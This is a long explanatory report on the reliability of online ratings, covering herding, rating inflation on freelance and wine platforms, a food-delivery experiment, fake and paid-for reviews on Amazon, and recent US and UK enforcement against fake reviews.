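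In the markets where the better quiz depended on age, a small average benefit is still possible, because the experiment could reliably detect only a change of £0.29 or more, about two-thirds of the gain in the other markets. A one-star lead for the younger people's quiz raised younger participants' earnings by £0.77. Older participants lost an estimated £0.19, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the two groups' responses differed by a statistically significant amount. The researchers added this test after registering their plan, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main comparison.

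Which group benefited depended partly on who arrived first. In a pretest, people earned about £1.50 more on the quiz made for their age group, and in the markets each extra pound added about half a star to a rating. A quiz should therefore get roughly 0.75 stars more from the people it suits. Suppose those people give it 4.25 stars and everyone else gives it 3.5, and that most of the early arrivals are young. The younger people's quiz gets several ratings of 4.25, while two young people try the other quiz and give it 3.5. Later arrivals of both ages then favour the younger people's quiz. As older people take it and do badly, its average falls to about 3.9, but this is still above 3.5, so hardly anyone takes the other quiz and corrects its rating.

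Some copies of the market converged on one quiz and some on the other. The spread between copies was twice what random variation in people's choices would produce, and none of 3,000 simulated draws produced a spread that large. The researchers estimated that raising the share of young people among the first 15 arrivals from 40% to 60% would make later quiz-takers roughly 20 percentage points more likely to choose the younger people's quiz. Experiments on music charts have found similar herding.

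In another set of markets, the researchers hid each quiz's score until it had five ratings, but this did not improve earnings. The age of the early arrivals no longer predicted later choices, but the first quiz to reach five ratings had the only visible score, and people followed that instead.

When participants saw separate averages for the two age groups, the last 15 arrivals earned 13% more than their counterparts who saw a single average. About two-thirds of participants who could compare ratings from their own age group chose the quiz that group preferred. They earned £4.09 on average, compared with £2.73 for those who didn't. Because people chose whether to follow the ratings, the 13% difference is a better measure of the design's effect than the gap between those two groups.

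Personal recommendations raised average earnings by about as much. The researchers predicted each person's earnings from age, gender, confidence and attitude to risk, and 91% of participants followed the resulting advice. But the predictions were based only on people who had chosen to take a quiz, and the system never advised anyone to take the safe payment. Among participants who took the quiz suited to their age, those with personal recommendations earned about £0.40 less than those who saw separate ratings, possibly because the advice led some people to take a quiz when they should have taken the safe payment.

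A shop that wants to copy the separate averages must first know which differences between customers matter. The experiment was designed so that age mattered, but buyers of running shoes may differ in weight, stride and the surfaces they run on. When a shop can't identify the groups, the spread of ratings may still help shoppers. He and Bond (2015), in *Why Is the Crowd Divided?*, argue that people interpret split opinions according to how much they think tastes differ for that kind of product. A mixture of one-star and five-star ratings may suggest that a painting has an unusual style, but that a smoke alarm is unreliably made.

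Splitting the ratings also makes each average noisier. With the spreads assumed earlier, dividing sixteen ratings equally between two groups cuts the reliability of each average from 0.5 to 0.33. Splitting is worthwhile when the groups want opposite things, as in the quiz markets, but not when they mostly agree.

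## Rating inflation on a freelance marketplace and a wine app

Raters' standards can drift over the years, so the same star rating can mean different things at different times. Rating inflation is a rise in ratings without a matching rise in raters' satisfaction or in quality. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen in all five online marketplaces they examined. Two were for freelance work, and the others were for home rentals, rentals of a durable item and a local service.

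Filippas, Horton and Golden's (2020) most detailed data come from a site where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming and data entry. In a longer manuscript of the same paper, they report that the share of jobs with a perfect five stars grew from 33% to 85% in six years. The average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and almost half of that rise came in 2007.

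After each job, the employer scores the worker on six criteria, including skills, quality of work and communication, and the site combines these into one score. Workers also rate employers, but neither side sees the other's score before giving its own, so a worker can't give a low score in retaliation for one. About 82% of employers leave feedback, so missing ratings should distort the average much less than at a shop where only 1–2% of buyers write a review.

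The rise could have been genuine if the site matched people to jobs better, prices fell, or weak workers left. Filippas and colleagues found a similar rise among first-time employers, first-time workers, pairs who had never worked together, jobs under $100 and jobs over $1,000. A change in the mix of jobs or a growing number of repeat hires can't explain that. But an improvement to the site could have made all these groups more satisfied, and ruling that out requires a separate measure of satisfaction.

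### Separating satisfaction from lower standards

The method needs a second measure that raters have less reason to exaggerate. The researchers use early data to learn which star ratings go with which values of that measure, then use that relationship to estimate what the average later rating would have been under the old standards. Inflation is the amount by which the actual average exceeds this estimate.

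The freelance marketplace began asking employers for a private score, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. From June 2014, it asked how likely they were to recommend the worker, on a scale from 0 to 10. By February 2015 the average private score had fallen, while the average public score had risen slightly. The same employers gave both scores for the same jobs, so greater satisfaction is unlikely to explain the rise in public scores.

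Private scores existed for only a short time, but employers had written comments since the site's early days. The researchers trained a model on 1,492 early reviews to predict the stars from the words and short phrases in the comment, and then applied it to later comments. The actual average went from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the average predicted from the text reached only 4.25:

inflation's share of the rise = (4.86 − 4.25)/(4.86 − 3.96) = 0.61/0.90 ≈ 68%

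The researchers attributed the other 0.29 stars to real improvement. When they varied the model and the training period, they still attributed more than half of the rise to inflation. The published article says only that inflation accounts for much of the rise.

They also compared the scores given alongside the same phrases in 2008 and 2015, which requires no model. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Scores also rose for "unresponsive" and "would not hire again", and for praise such as "good job", where they had less room to rise because they were already high.

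### How accurate the 68% is

Written comments can inflate too. One employer on the site praised "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development", and comments in general became more positive during the months when private scores were falling. If employers now write "great" where they would once have written "good", the model counts some of the inflation as satisfaction, and the true share due to inflation is above 68%. Filippas and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as a lower bound.

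However, noise in the text has the opposite effect. A short comment is only a rough guide to how satisfied somebody was, so a well-fitted model makes cautious predictions that stay close to the average of the reviews it learned from. If satisfaction later rises by δ stars, the average prediction rises by only about rδ, where r is the reliability of the text as a measure of satisfaction. An increase of 0.29 in the predictions would then indicate a real improvement of 0.29/r. If the text itself does not inflate, this gives:

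| Reliability of the text | Real improvement in stars | Inflation in stars | Inflation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 68% |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 36% |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 19% |

The 68% could therefore be too high or too low, so it is not a safe lower bound. The other two comparisons are better evidence that inflation happened at all. Noise can shrink a change in satisfaction but can't turn a rise into a fall, so it doesn't explain why private and public scores moved in opposite directions. An employer who wrote "terrible" in 2015 may have been slightly less unhappy than one who wrote it in 2008, but that would hardly add a full star.

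### Why a mild score becomes a bad one

For a time, the marketplace privately asked employers whether they would hire the same worker again. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave the worker four stars or more, about as many as gave one star. Hardly any employers praised a worker privately but gave a bad public score. Careless clicking would have produced mistakes in both directions, so these employers were probably being lenient on purpose.

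A bad public score makes it harder for the worker to find the next job. Some of that harm comes back to the employer who gave the score, who may feel guilty, receive complaints or lose the worker's cooperation. Filippas and colleagues call this a reflected cost. It explains why scores are high, but scores will keep rising only if a given score becomes more harmful over time.

Four stars seems to have become a bad rating on the freelance marketplace. At the start of 2007, when the average was 3.74, a four-star score would have improved a typical worker's standing, but by 2016 it would have lowered it. An employer who thinks a job was just fine and doesn't want to punish the worker now has to give five stars. This raises the average further and makes 4.5 look worse too.

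The researchers also built a formal model, which has only two scores, good and bad. Some workers succeed with a high probability q_H and others with a lower probability q_L, and employers pay each worker what they expect the work to be worth, given the worker's latest score. After a failed job, an employer gains b from telling the truth but feels a fraction c of the pay the worker will lose, Δw. The employer gives a false good score if b ≤ cΔw. The worker's loss is

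Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)²/(k − pk²)

where θ is the share of high-quality workers, k is the share of jobs that fail, and p is the share of employers who report failures honestly.

Suppose half the workers succeed in 90% of jobs and the other half in 50%, and a successful job is worth $100 to the employer. Then 30% of jobs fail, and if every employer reports honestly, a bad score costs a worker $19 on the next job. Now suppose each employer values honesty at $5, and the fraction c of the worker's loss that falls on the employer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across employers. In the long run, only about a third of employers will report failures honestly. The share of good scores rises from 70% to 90%, although the work is no better.

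In this example the cost of a bad score falls from $19 to about $15, because a good score is no longer strong evidence of quality. Inflation therefore slows itself down in the formal model, whereas in the informal account it leads to more inflation. The two differ because the model has only two scores, so there is no middle score that could turn into a bad one. The model matches the general shape of the data, which rose steeply at first and then levelled off, but it doesn't capture how people came to see four stars as an insult.

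Sellers can also raise their scores by charging low introductory prices. In the *Harvesting Ratings* model, later buyers can't tell whether a newcomer's good ratings came from quality or the discount. This makes it harder for good newcomers to prove themselves, so fewer enter the market. Buyers who got a bargain would probably also write warmer comments, so a text-based method would attribute the resulting rise in scores to greater satisfaction.

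### When private scores began to count

A policy change on the freelance site tested the reflected-cost explanation. In March 2015, after collecting private scores for ten months, the site announced that it would start showing each worker's average private score to future employers. It updated the average only after five new scores had come in, so that workers could not tell who had given which score.

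Private scores began to rise immediately after the announcement, while the scores predicted from written comments barely changed. This is what one would expect if employers had been lenient partly to spare the worker. If they had only feared an angry worker, the announcement should have changed little, since their individual scores remained hidden. The gap between private and predicted scores widened by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, and by about the same amount when the researchers compared each employer's scores before and after the announcement. When they allowed for a trend, they found an initial jump of 0.07 points, followed by a further 0.01 each month.

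This result could reflect employers' concern for workers or pressure from workers. Filippas and colleagues acknowledge that workers may have started telling employers how much the private score mattered, or offering to redo poor work in return for a better score. The effect was small, at about 8% of a standard deviation. The test supports the idea that raters become more lenient when their scores have consequences, but it does not show that this caused most of the long rise in public scores.

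### Inflation on Vivino

If raters inflate scores to avoid hurting someone's chances of getting work, wine ratings should inflate less than freelancer ratings. Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, studied over 5 million English-language reviews from Vivino, an app and website where people rate, discuss and buy wine. The average rating rose from 3.67 stars in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020. This rise is much smaller than the one on the freelance site, as the reflected-cost explanation predicts, but it still has to be explained.

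Janssen and Ribar also trained a model to predict stars from text. Its average prediction barely changed, from 3.76 in 2014 to 3.77 at the end of the period. A separate measure of how positive the wording was, which did not use the stars, was also flat. Noise in the text is less of a problem here than on the freelance site. If drinkers had come to like the wines 0.19 stars more, even a model that captured only a third of that increase would have shown a rise of about 0.06 stars.

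The sample is a bigger concern because it contains at most the 100 latest reviews of each wine, and a popular wine can collect that many quickly. The reviews from 2014 must therefore come largely from wines that few people reviewed, while those from 2020 include many popular ones. Janssen and Ribar cite research that found higher scores for more popular wines on Vivino and attributed them to a community effect. If popularity raises star ratings more than it changes the wording of reviews, some of the apparent inflation may only reflect the changing mix of wines. Following the same reviewers over several years would help separate inflation from the change in mix.

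Janssen and Ribar expected experts to resist inflation, because reviewers with a following have a reputation to protect. They classed roughly the top fifth of users by number of followers as experts, a threshold of only about five followers. These users wrote 57% of the reviews. Predicting star ratings from the wording of reviews gave a typical error of 0.50 stars for experts and 0.60 for everyone else. Experts wrote more about acid and tannin, while other users preferred vaguer words such as "smooth" and mentioned price more often.

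But experts' ratings rose too, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they rose faster. Its introduction gives an increase of 0.20 stars for experts and 0.15 for others between 2014 and 2020, but its monthly figures, from January 2014 to December 2020, imply 0.22 for experts and 0.25 for others. It concludes that the two groups were equally susceptible. Because the differences are so small, the safest reading is that having followers did not protect against rating inflation.

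Guilt towards a winemaker seems unlikely to explain most of these ratings, especially as many people use Vivino just to record what they drank. Janssen and Ribar suggest several general causes of inflation, including social pressure, a change in who leaves ratings, and incentives created by the platform. Users may also copy one another. After an expert's rating, the next rating of the same wine was identical 40.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% after a non-expert's. Many of those matches would occur by chance, though, and copying alone doesn't explain why scores rose rather than fell.

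### Whether the ranking survives

If every seller's score rose by the same amount, buyers would lose nothing once they got used to the new scale. Horton says in INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022) that reputation systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance". The private answers on the freelance site can be used to test this claim, because they show how many satisfied and dissatisfied employers gave a public score in the top band, 4.75 to 5 stars.

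| Would you hire this worker again? | Share of employers | Share of these giving a top public score |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 96% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 16% |

From these figures we can calculate that only about 5% of top scores came from employers who would probably or definitely not rehire the worker, compared with 57% of lower scores. If we pick one job with a satisfied employer and one with a dissatisfied employer, there is a 67% chance that only the satisfied one gave a top score, and a less than 3% chance that only the dissatisfied one did. In most of the remaining cases both gave top scores. So individual public scores were still quite informative, even after most of the inflation had happened. But this only shows that they matched employers' private opinions, which may be a poor guide to the quality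 of the code or the translation.

Inflation makes it slower to learn how good a freelancer is. Suppose one freelancer fails in 10% of jobs and another in 30%, and honest employers give a bad score after each failure. If half of the disappointed employers start giving good scores, the shares of bad scores fall to 5% and 15%. The better freelancer still gets fewer bad scores on average, but an employer now needs about 2.3 times as many ratings of each to tell them apart with the same confidence. New freelancers are the hardest to judge because they have few ratings.

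Inflation can also change how sellers rank against each other if they collected their ratings at different times. A worker who earned 4.3 stars when raters were strict may have been better than one who earned 4.7 when raters were lenient. The freelance site limits this problem by displaying scores from the last six months most prominently. If Amazon's raters also became more lenient, old ratings may partly explain why stars matched test results less well among older products in the German comparison.

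### What higher scores did to food orders

Ratings usually inflate gradually, while sellers, prices and customers are also changing, so the effect on buyers is hard to isolate. For *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, Aziz, Li and Telang worked with a food delivery company in a large Asian city to inflate ratings suddenly. The company had earlier lowered its displayed scores and spread them further apart because it found them too similar to be useful. In one neighbourhood, 35 of the 48 restaurants had a score of 4.1, 4.2 or 4.3 before the change.

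More than a year later, in April 2017, the researchers had the company undo this adjustment in one fairly isolated neighbourhood and keep it everywhere else. The average displayed score of the 48 restaurants there rose from 3.45 to 4.16, the variance between restaurants fell by 55%, and the number of different scores fell from 12 to 8. The food had not changed, and average spending per order did not change detectably, which suggests that restaurants did not respond by raising prices.

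Over the next four weeks, the researchers compared customers in that neighbourhood with those in the rest of the city. Customers ordered about 3.5% more often than they otherwise would have, although the evidence is statistically weak. Those who ordered tried about 7% fewer new restaurants, and sales shifted towards already popular restaurants. Aziz and colleagues argue that higher scores made ordering more attractive, while more similar scores made it riskier to try an unfamiliar restaurant. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm which change had which effect because the average and the spread of scores changed on the same day.

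The decline in trying new restaurants is better supported than the increase in orders. In a comparison with a group of customers who had similar habits, the number of new restaurants tried fell by 25%, with a plausible range of 6% to 40%, and the increase in orders was no longer distinguishable from zero. Both results come from a single neighbourhood, where another local event could have changed people's habits in the same month. Four weeks may also be too short for customers to learn that a score of 4.2 is now ordinary, and the extra orders might disappear once they do.

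After the experiment, the company removed the adjustment throughout the city and eventually across the country. Its priority at that stage was to increase orders, and customers had ordered more when scores were higher and less informative.

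## Fake and paid-for reviews on Amazon

A fake review is one that somebody buys or writes to change a rating rather than to report a customer's experience honestly. Lenient raters raise most sellers' scores together, but a fake review raises only the score of the seller who paid for it, so fakes can change how products rank even when every genuine customer rates honestly.

### How sellers buy reviews

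Much of the trade in Amazon reviews takes place in private Facebook groups. A seller posts a product and asks for volunteers, who buy it on Amazon at full price and leave authentic-sounding five-star reviews. The seller then refunds the price, taxes and fees through PayPal, and some sellers add a commission of $5 to $10, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How Fake Customer Reviews Do and Don't Work*. Because the volunteers bought the product, their reviews can look like any others from confirmed buyers, which Amazon gives extra weight. Osborne (2026) adds in *Five Stars Only*, a paper for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, that specialised websites also sell reviews, using either people or bots.

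Estimates of how many reviews are fake differ too much to be useful. One analysis of 720 million Amazon reviews classed about 42% as fake or unreliable. *Fake and misleading reviews*, by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites an estimate from a company called Truth Engine that up to 50% of online reviews in general are fake. Amazon told the British consumer organisation Which? that over 99% of the reviews its customers had read in the past month were authentic. These figures measure different things, and an analyst who sees only the reviews has to guess which ones sellers paid for.

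### What bought reviews did to ratings and sales

In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio observed sellers recruiting reviewers in Facebook groups instead of guessing which products had fake reviews. Over nine months, research assistants in the groups recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for reviews. The researchers then tracked those products' ratings, prices and sales ranks on Amazon. Some of the products already had many reviews and a high average rating, so neither proves that a product's reviews are honest.

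After a seller began recruiting reviewers, the average of each week's new ratings rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* reports that ratings began to fall again after about two weeks. Sales rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results and stayed there for several weeks.

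Shoppers see the average of all a product's ratings, and fake ratings raise that average much more when the product is new and has few ratings. Ten five-star fakes raise an average of 3.8 to 4.2 if the product has 20 honest ratings, but only to 3.82 if it has 500.

Fake ratings also make the average look more reliable than it is, because they increase the number of ratings behind it. With the spreads assumed earlier, a sensible shopper would give an average of 20 ratings a weight of 0.56 and an average of 30 a weight of 0.65. If the extra ten are fake, the shopper trusts the average more even though the fakes have made it less accurate.

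Many sellers also cut prices and advertised more while they were recruiting reviewers, so the reviews may not have caused the rise in sales. To separate these causes, the researchers used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted reviews at a much higher rate than normal. Some sellers happened to recruit just before or during the purge, so they ran the same kind of campaign but gained few or no extra reviews. The researchers compared the change in these sellers' sales with the change for sellers who recruited at other times. They estimated that bought reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

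The purge also coincided with the first weeks of the pandemic in the United States, when demand rose sharply for some goods and fell sharply for others. The comparison accounts for anything that affected all products in the same week, but not for demand rising for webcams while it fell for suitcases. That would bias the result only if the sellers hit by the purge sold different kinds of goods from the rest. The researchers found that the two groups were similar and that their sales had followed similar trends beforehand. The evidence that bought reviews increase sales is therefore fairly strong, but the exact size of the effect is less certain.

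### Advertising for good products or cover for bad ones

Some economists have argued that fake reviews could be harmless or even useful. A good new product has no ratings, so few people buy it and it stays unrated. Paying for the first few reviews could solve this problem, much as an advertising campaign would. In a 2006 theoretical paper, Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed that under certain conditions the sellers with the best products would buy the most fake reviews, so a high rating would still indicate a good product.

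He and colleagues found that the average of new ratings on Amazon fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks of a seller's last post recruiting paid reviewers. The share of one-star reviews rose substantially, and sales declined. If sellers usually bought reviews to advertise good products, honest buyers would like what they received, and ratings would stay high after the payments stopped. The increase in one-star reviews was strongest for young products, the ones for which paid reviews are supposed to be useful advertising.

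Part of this fall occurs simply because the fake reviews stop. Suppose that half of a product's new reviews are fake and that 10% of its honest reviewers give one star. The one-star share will be 5% during the campaign and 10% after it, even if honest opinion stays the same. Even a good product's average would therefore drop a little. But this effect can only return ratings to their honest level, and 4.1 is lower than the 4.3 that the products were getting before the researchers first saw their sellers recruiting reviewers. If some of those earlier ratings were fake too, the honest level was already below 4.3, which also gives little support to the advertising argument.

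Inflated ratings raise expectations, so some of the one-star reviews may come from buyers who expected an excellent product and got a mediocre one. Those buyers were still misled, but we can't tell from the ratings alone how bad the products were.

Fake reviews also cost less for sellers of shoddy goods, which weakens the advertising argument. For example, a seller might charge $25 for headphones that cost $5 to make and deliver, give Amazon 15% of the price, and pay the reviewer a $5 commission. The seller receives $21.25 from the sale and refunds the reviewer $25, so the review costs $13.75 including the headphones and commission. For a better pair that sells at the same price but costs $12 to make and deliver, a review would cost $20.75.

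Products with high star ratings on Amazon can do badly in laboratory tests. *Amazon tech with fake reviews rated 'Don't Buy' in Which? labs* (Lester) describes Which?'s tests of eight products whose Amazon pages showed signs of fake reviews. Enacfire headphones averaging 4.9 stars scored 39%, with very poor sound and a battery that lasted little more than three hours. Yineme headphones, with 4.3 stars from more than 800 reviews, also scored 39%. Their review count later fell from 1,160 to 45 in about two weeks, presumably because Amazon removed suspicious reviews, and their average dropped to 3.6 stars. A speaker with 4.3 stars did better, at 57%. Which? chose all eight products because their reviews looked suspicious, so these scores don't show how often highly rated products are bad.

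### An experiment with products of known quality

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, used Which? test results to measure how fake reviews affect shoppers' choices. Which? funded the study. In February 2020, 10,000 British adults visited an imitation of Amazon, chose a product type (headphones, dash cams or cordless vacuum cleaners), and then picked one of five products at the same price. Which? had rated one a Best Buy, one a Don't Buy and the other three in between, but participants didn't see those ratings. They had a reason to choose carefully because some of them, drawn by lottery, received the product they had picked.

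The control group saw the real Amazon stars and seven written reviews of each product. A second group saw the same pages, except that the Don't Buy product had 4.8 stars, an average of 1.43 more than its real rating. The higher rating also moved it up the search results. These changes made people 5.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, a 55% increase.

A third group saw the inflated stars along with gushing written reviews adapted from real ones on Amazon. The text raised the share choosing the worst product by about 6 more percentage points and lowered the share choosing the Best Buy by 3.6 points. We calculate from these figures that the stars and text together raised the worst product's share from about 10.5% to about 22%. Someone picking at random would have chosen it 20% of the time.

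Another group read more obvious fakes, in which the writer admitted to being paid or had clearly reviewed the wrong product, and these had a similar effect on choices. People who shopped online more often were more affected.

The economists also explain why a suspicious shopper can still be swayed. In their model, a shopper doesn't know the share θ of genuine reviewers who would praise a product, and believes that a review is genuine with probability q. Fakes are always positive. After one positive review, the shopper's estimate of θ rises by

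increase = q × Var(θ)/(q × E[θ] + 1 − q)

where E[θ] is the shopper's estimate beforehand and Var(θ) measures how unsure they were. If every value of θ from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely at first, the estimate starts at 50%. One positive review raises it to 67% if the shopper is sure that the review is genuine, to 56% if there is an even chance, and to 51% if there is only a one-in-ten chance. The effect disappears only when the shopper is certain that the review is fake. In the experiment too, fakes influenced people who distrusted reviews, but less than they influenced others.

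To estimate how much money shoppers lost through bad choices, the researchers gave another 1,000 people full information about each product and asked what they would pay for it. They used a procedure that rewards honest answers, in which each person names the most they would pay, a price is drawn at random, and the person buys at that price if it is no higher than the amount they named. Inflated stars and fake text together cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar spent.

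The experiment shows convincingly that fake reviews steer people towards worse products, but the 12-cent figure is probably too high for an ordinary purchase. The fakes in the experiment raised the displayed average by 1.43 stars, while recruiting reviewers on Amazon raised the average of new ratings by about 0.2 stars. The control group also had unusually good information, because the researchers had selected written reviews that agreed with the Which? tests. Participants had to pick one of the five products, so they couldn't respond to doubtful reviews by buying nothing.

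A warning at the top of the search page, which told shoppers that some reviews were false and how to spot them, removed about 44% of the harm from fake reviews. It cut the share of shoppers choosing the Don't Buy product by 23%. The Best Buy gained nothing, so those shoppers moved to the mediocre products. Osborne writes that awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews. Both findings can hold if a warning works mainly when shoppers see it while they are choosing.

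AI can now write fluent fake reviews in any quantity. The CMA advises shoppers to be wary of reviews that seem too slick or use very similar wording, but it doesn't estimate how common AI-written reviews are. If clumsy fakes already worked about as well as careful ones, better prose may not make shoppers much easier to fool. In the Facebook trade, most of the expense is the purchase and refund, which AI doesn't make cheaper. AI probably matters more on sites where people can post a review without buying anything, and for detection methods that depend on wording.

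### Misinformation and mistrust

Fake reviews can also do harm by making shoppers doubt honest ratings. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) set out to measure this harm separately from the harm done by false information. They combined data on products whose sellers were caught recruiting reviewers on Facebook with data on close competitors, and surveyed Amazon shoppers about fake reviews, paying them for accurate answers. They then modeled how people judge quality from ratings they only partly trust, and used the model to simulate a market without fake reviews.

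Shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fakes were but were poor at telling which products had them. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports that they were especially suspicious of five-star averages, even though a high average is a poor sign of manipulation. They paid little attention to the number of reviews, which is a better guide. Participants believed they could recognise fakes by the wording, but reading the reviews did not make them more accurate. This casts doubt on the CMA's first tip for avoiding fakes, which is to read the reviews.

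Fake reviews hurt some customers more than others. If they make a poor toaster look good and its seller raises the price, people who would have bought it anyway lose only the price increase. People who switched because of the reviews lose more, because they end up with a worse toaster than they would otherwise have chosen. A competitor without fake reviews may cut its price to win customers back, so its remaining customers gain.

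In the model, sellers who bought reviews sold 27.2% more units on average while charging higher prices. Honest sellers sold 4.4% fewer and lowered their prices. The 2024 draft of *Misinformation and Mistrust* put the net loss to consumers at about 24 cents, or 1% of the median purchase price. That estimate is far below the 12% in the British experiment, but it covers a market where many people buy from honest sellers and some pay less because of the competition.

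When shoppers mistrust every high rating, a good product from an honest seller can't stand out by its rating and has to compete on price. Shoppers make worse choices but pay less, and the two effects largely cancel out. Honest sellers are worse off, because shoppers doubt the ratings they earned and they have to charge less.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that fake reviews eventually harm Amazon too, but that it has only a weak incentive to remove them. A platform earns money from the sales that fakes bring in. Removing them quietly is the most expensive policy in the short run, because the platform loses those sales while shoppers who haven't noticed the change trust its ratings no more than before. The most profitable policy would be to convince the public that it polices reviews strictly while removing only enough fakes to be believed. The food delivery company in the previous section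 had a similar reason to prefer high scores to informative ones.

The effect of fake reviews on Amazon's revenue is uncertain. In the 2024 draft, Amazon would have lost slightly by eliminating fakes altogether, while the later version finds that fakes ultimately harm it. The model takes the number of fakes as given, so it can't show how sellers would respond to stricter policing. Amazon told Which? that its investigators had prevented more than 13 million attempts to leave an inauthentic review in one year. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fakes up, but has made no finding against it.

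### Rewards for honest reviews

A seller can also reward customers for reviewing without telling them what to write. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Li and co-authors examined such a scheme on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. They found that better sellers were more likely to join and that the scheme made the market work better. Under the advertising argument, fake reviews would follow the same pattern.

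The difference probably lies in what the seller pays for. Suppose that 90% of one product's buyers are happy with it and only 50% of another's, and that both sellers offer $5 for any honest review. The first seller pays about $5.56 for each good review and gets one bad review for every nine good ones. The second pays $10 for each good review and gets one bad review for every good one. Only a confident seller would want to take part, so joining is a sign of quality. If buyers get the $5 only for giving five stars, both sellers pay the same amount for each good review, and joining is no longer a sign of quality.

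It isn't always clear whether a reward depends on a positive review. When Which? bought one of the suspicious vacuum cleaners, the box contained a scratchcard with a £5 prize for anyone who wrote a review and sent proof. Customers could guess that the seller wanted high ratings even if the card didn't mention stars, and one reviewer said the reward was for a five-star review. Lester also found a reviewer of the speaker who said the seller had offered a full refund for changing a critical review to five stars or deleting it.

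A reward can distort ratings even when it is offered to everyone, because people may feel grateful for it. But like an emailed request, it may also reduce selection bias. Whether an average of rewarded ratings is more accurate than an ordinary one depends on which effect is larger.

### The law in the United States and Britain

The American rule on reviews took effect on 21 October 2024. It prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission announces final rule banning fake reviews testimonials* (2024). It also prohibits rewards that require a review to be positive or negative, but not rewards offered regardless of what the review says. Courts can impose penalties of over $53,000 per violation on businesses that knowingly break the rule.

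The only significant enforcement in the first year or so of the FTC's Consumer Reviews Rule was a set of warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). In April 2026, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews written by its employees and of giving customers free products in exchange for five-star reviews. The company and its two owners later agreed to pay $750,000 under a final FTC order that also bans them from using fake reviews. In May, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly posted and bought five-star reviews for home repair firms that did not exist. The complaint seeks civil penalties under the rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews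 Rule*.

In the largest case so far, the clothing retailer Shein agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations, including that it published favourable reviews and suppressed or deleted critical ones. Hiding honest reviews can mislead shoppers as much as faking them. If 70 customers give five stars and 30 give one, the average is 3.8, but it rises to 4.5 if the shop hides 20 of the one-star reviews. The settlement also covers late deliveries and false claims about cotton, so the $100 million can't be attributed to the reviews alone. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports that Shein admits no liability, and China Money Network's *Shein to Pay $100 Million to Settle US FTC Claims* (2026) adds that the order needs a judge's approval.

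Britain has banned fake reviews since April 2025, along with paid reviews that don't clearly disclose the incentive. The ban also covers hiding negative reviews and showing misleading star ratings. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can rule that a company has broken the law without going to court, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Amazon and Google have promised the CMA that they will improve how they find and remove fake reviews.

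On 27 March 2026 the CMA opened five investigations. It is examining whether the car marketplace Autotrader and the review company Feefo left one-star reviews out of Autotrader's ratings, and whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria. It is also examining whether the food company Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews, and whether the rating system of the delivery service Just Eat inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers. The CMA had expected to give an update in September, but *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reported in mid-October that all five were continuing and that an update would follow in the coming months.

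## Crowds and critics on wine, film, books and music

No instrument can measure the quality of a novel the way a laboratory can time a smoke alarm's response, so researchers have to check ratings of wine, films, books and music against other people's judgements, usually those of critics or prize juries. When critics and the public disagree, either side may be wrong, or they may be judging different things. Some of the disagreement may also arise because experts score the same item differently on different occasions.

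### How consistent expert judges are

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, reports a test of 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges tasted 30 wines, which included sets of three glasses from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within one medal group, and another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

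Long experience doesn't seem to make wine judges consistent. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* sets out a consistency test that accounts for the chance of passing by luck. Few judges at a major competition passed it, and many who failed had worked in the wine industry for a long time.

When a crowd's ratings are compared with an inconsistent judge's scores, the judge's errors lower the correlation, however accurate the crowd is. If a single judge's scores have a reliability of 0.3, the attenuation formula implies that a crowd whose average matched true quality perfectly would correlate with that judge at only √0.3, or about 0.55. Low agreement between a crowd and one critic is therefore weak evidence against the crowd. Averaging several judges gives a more reliable benchmark. If the judges share a standard and make independent errors, the average of four such judges has a reliability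 of 0.63, and the average of twenty has a reliability of 0.90.

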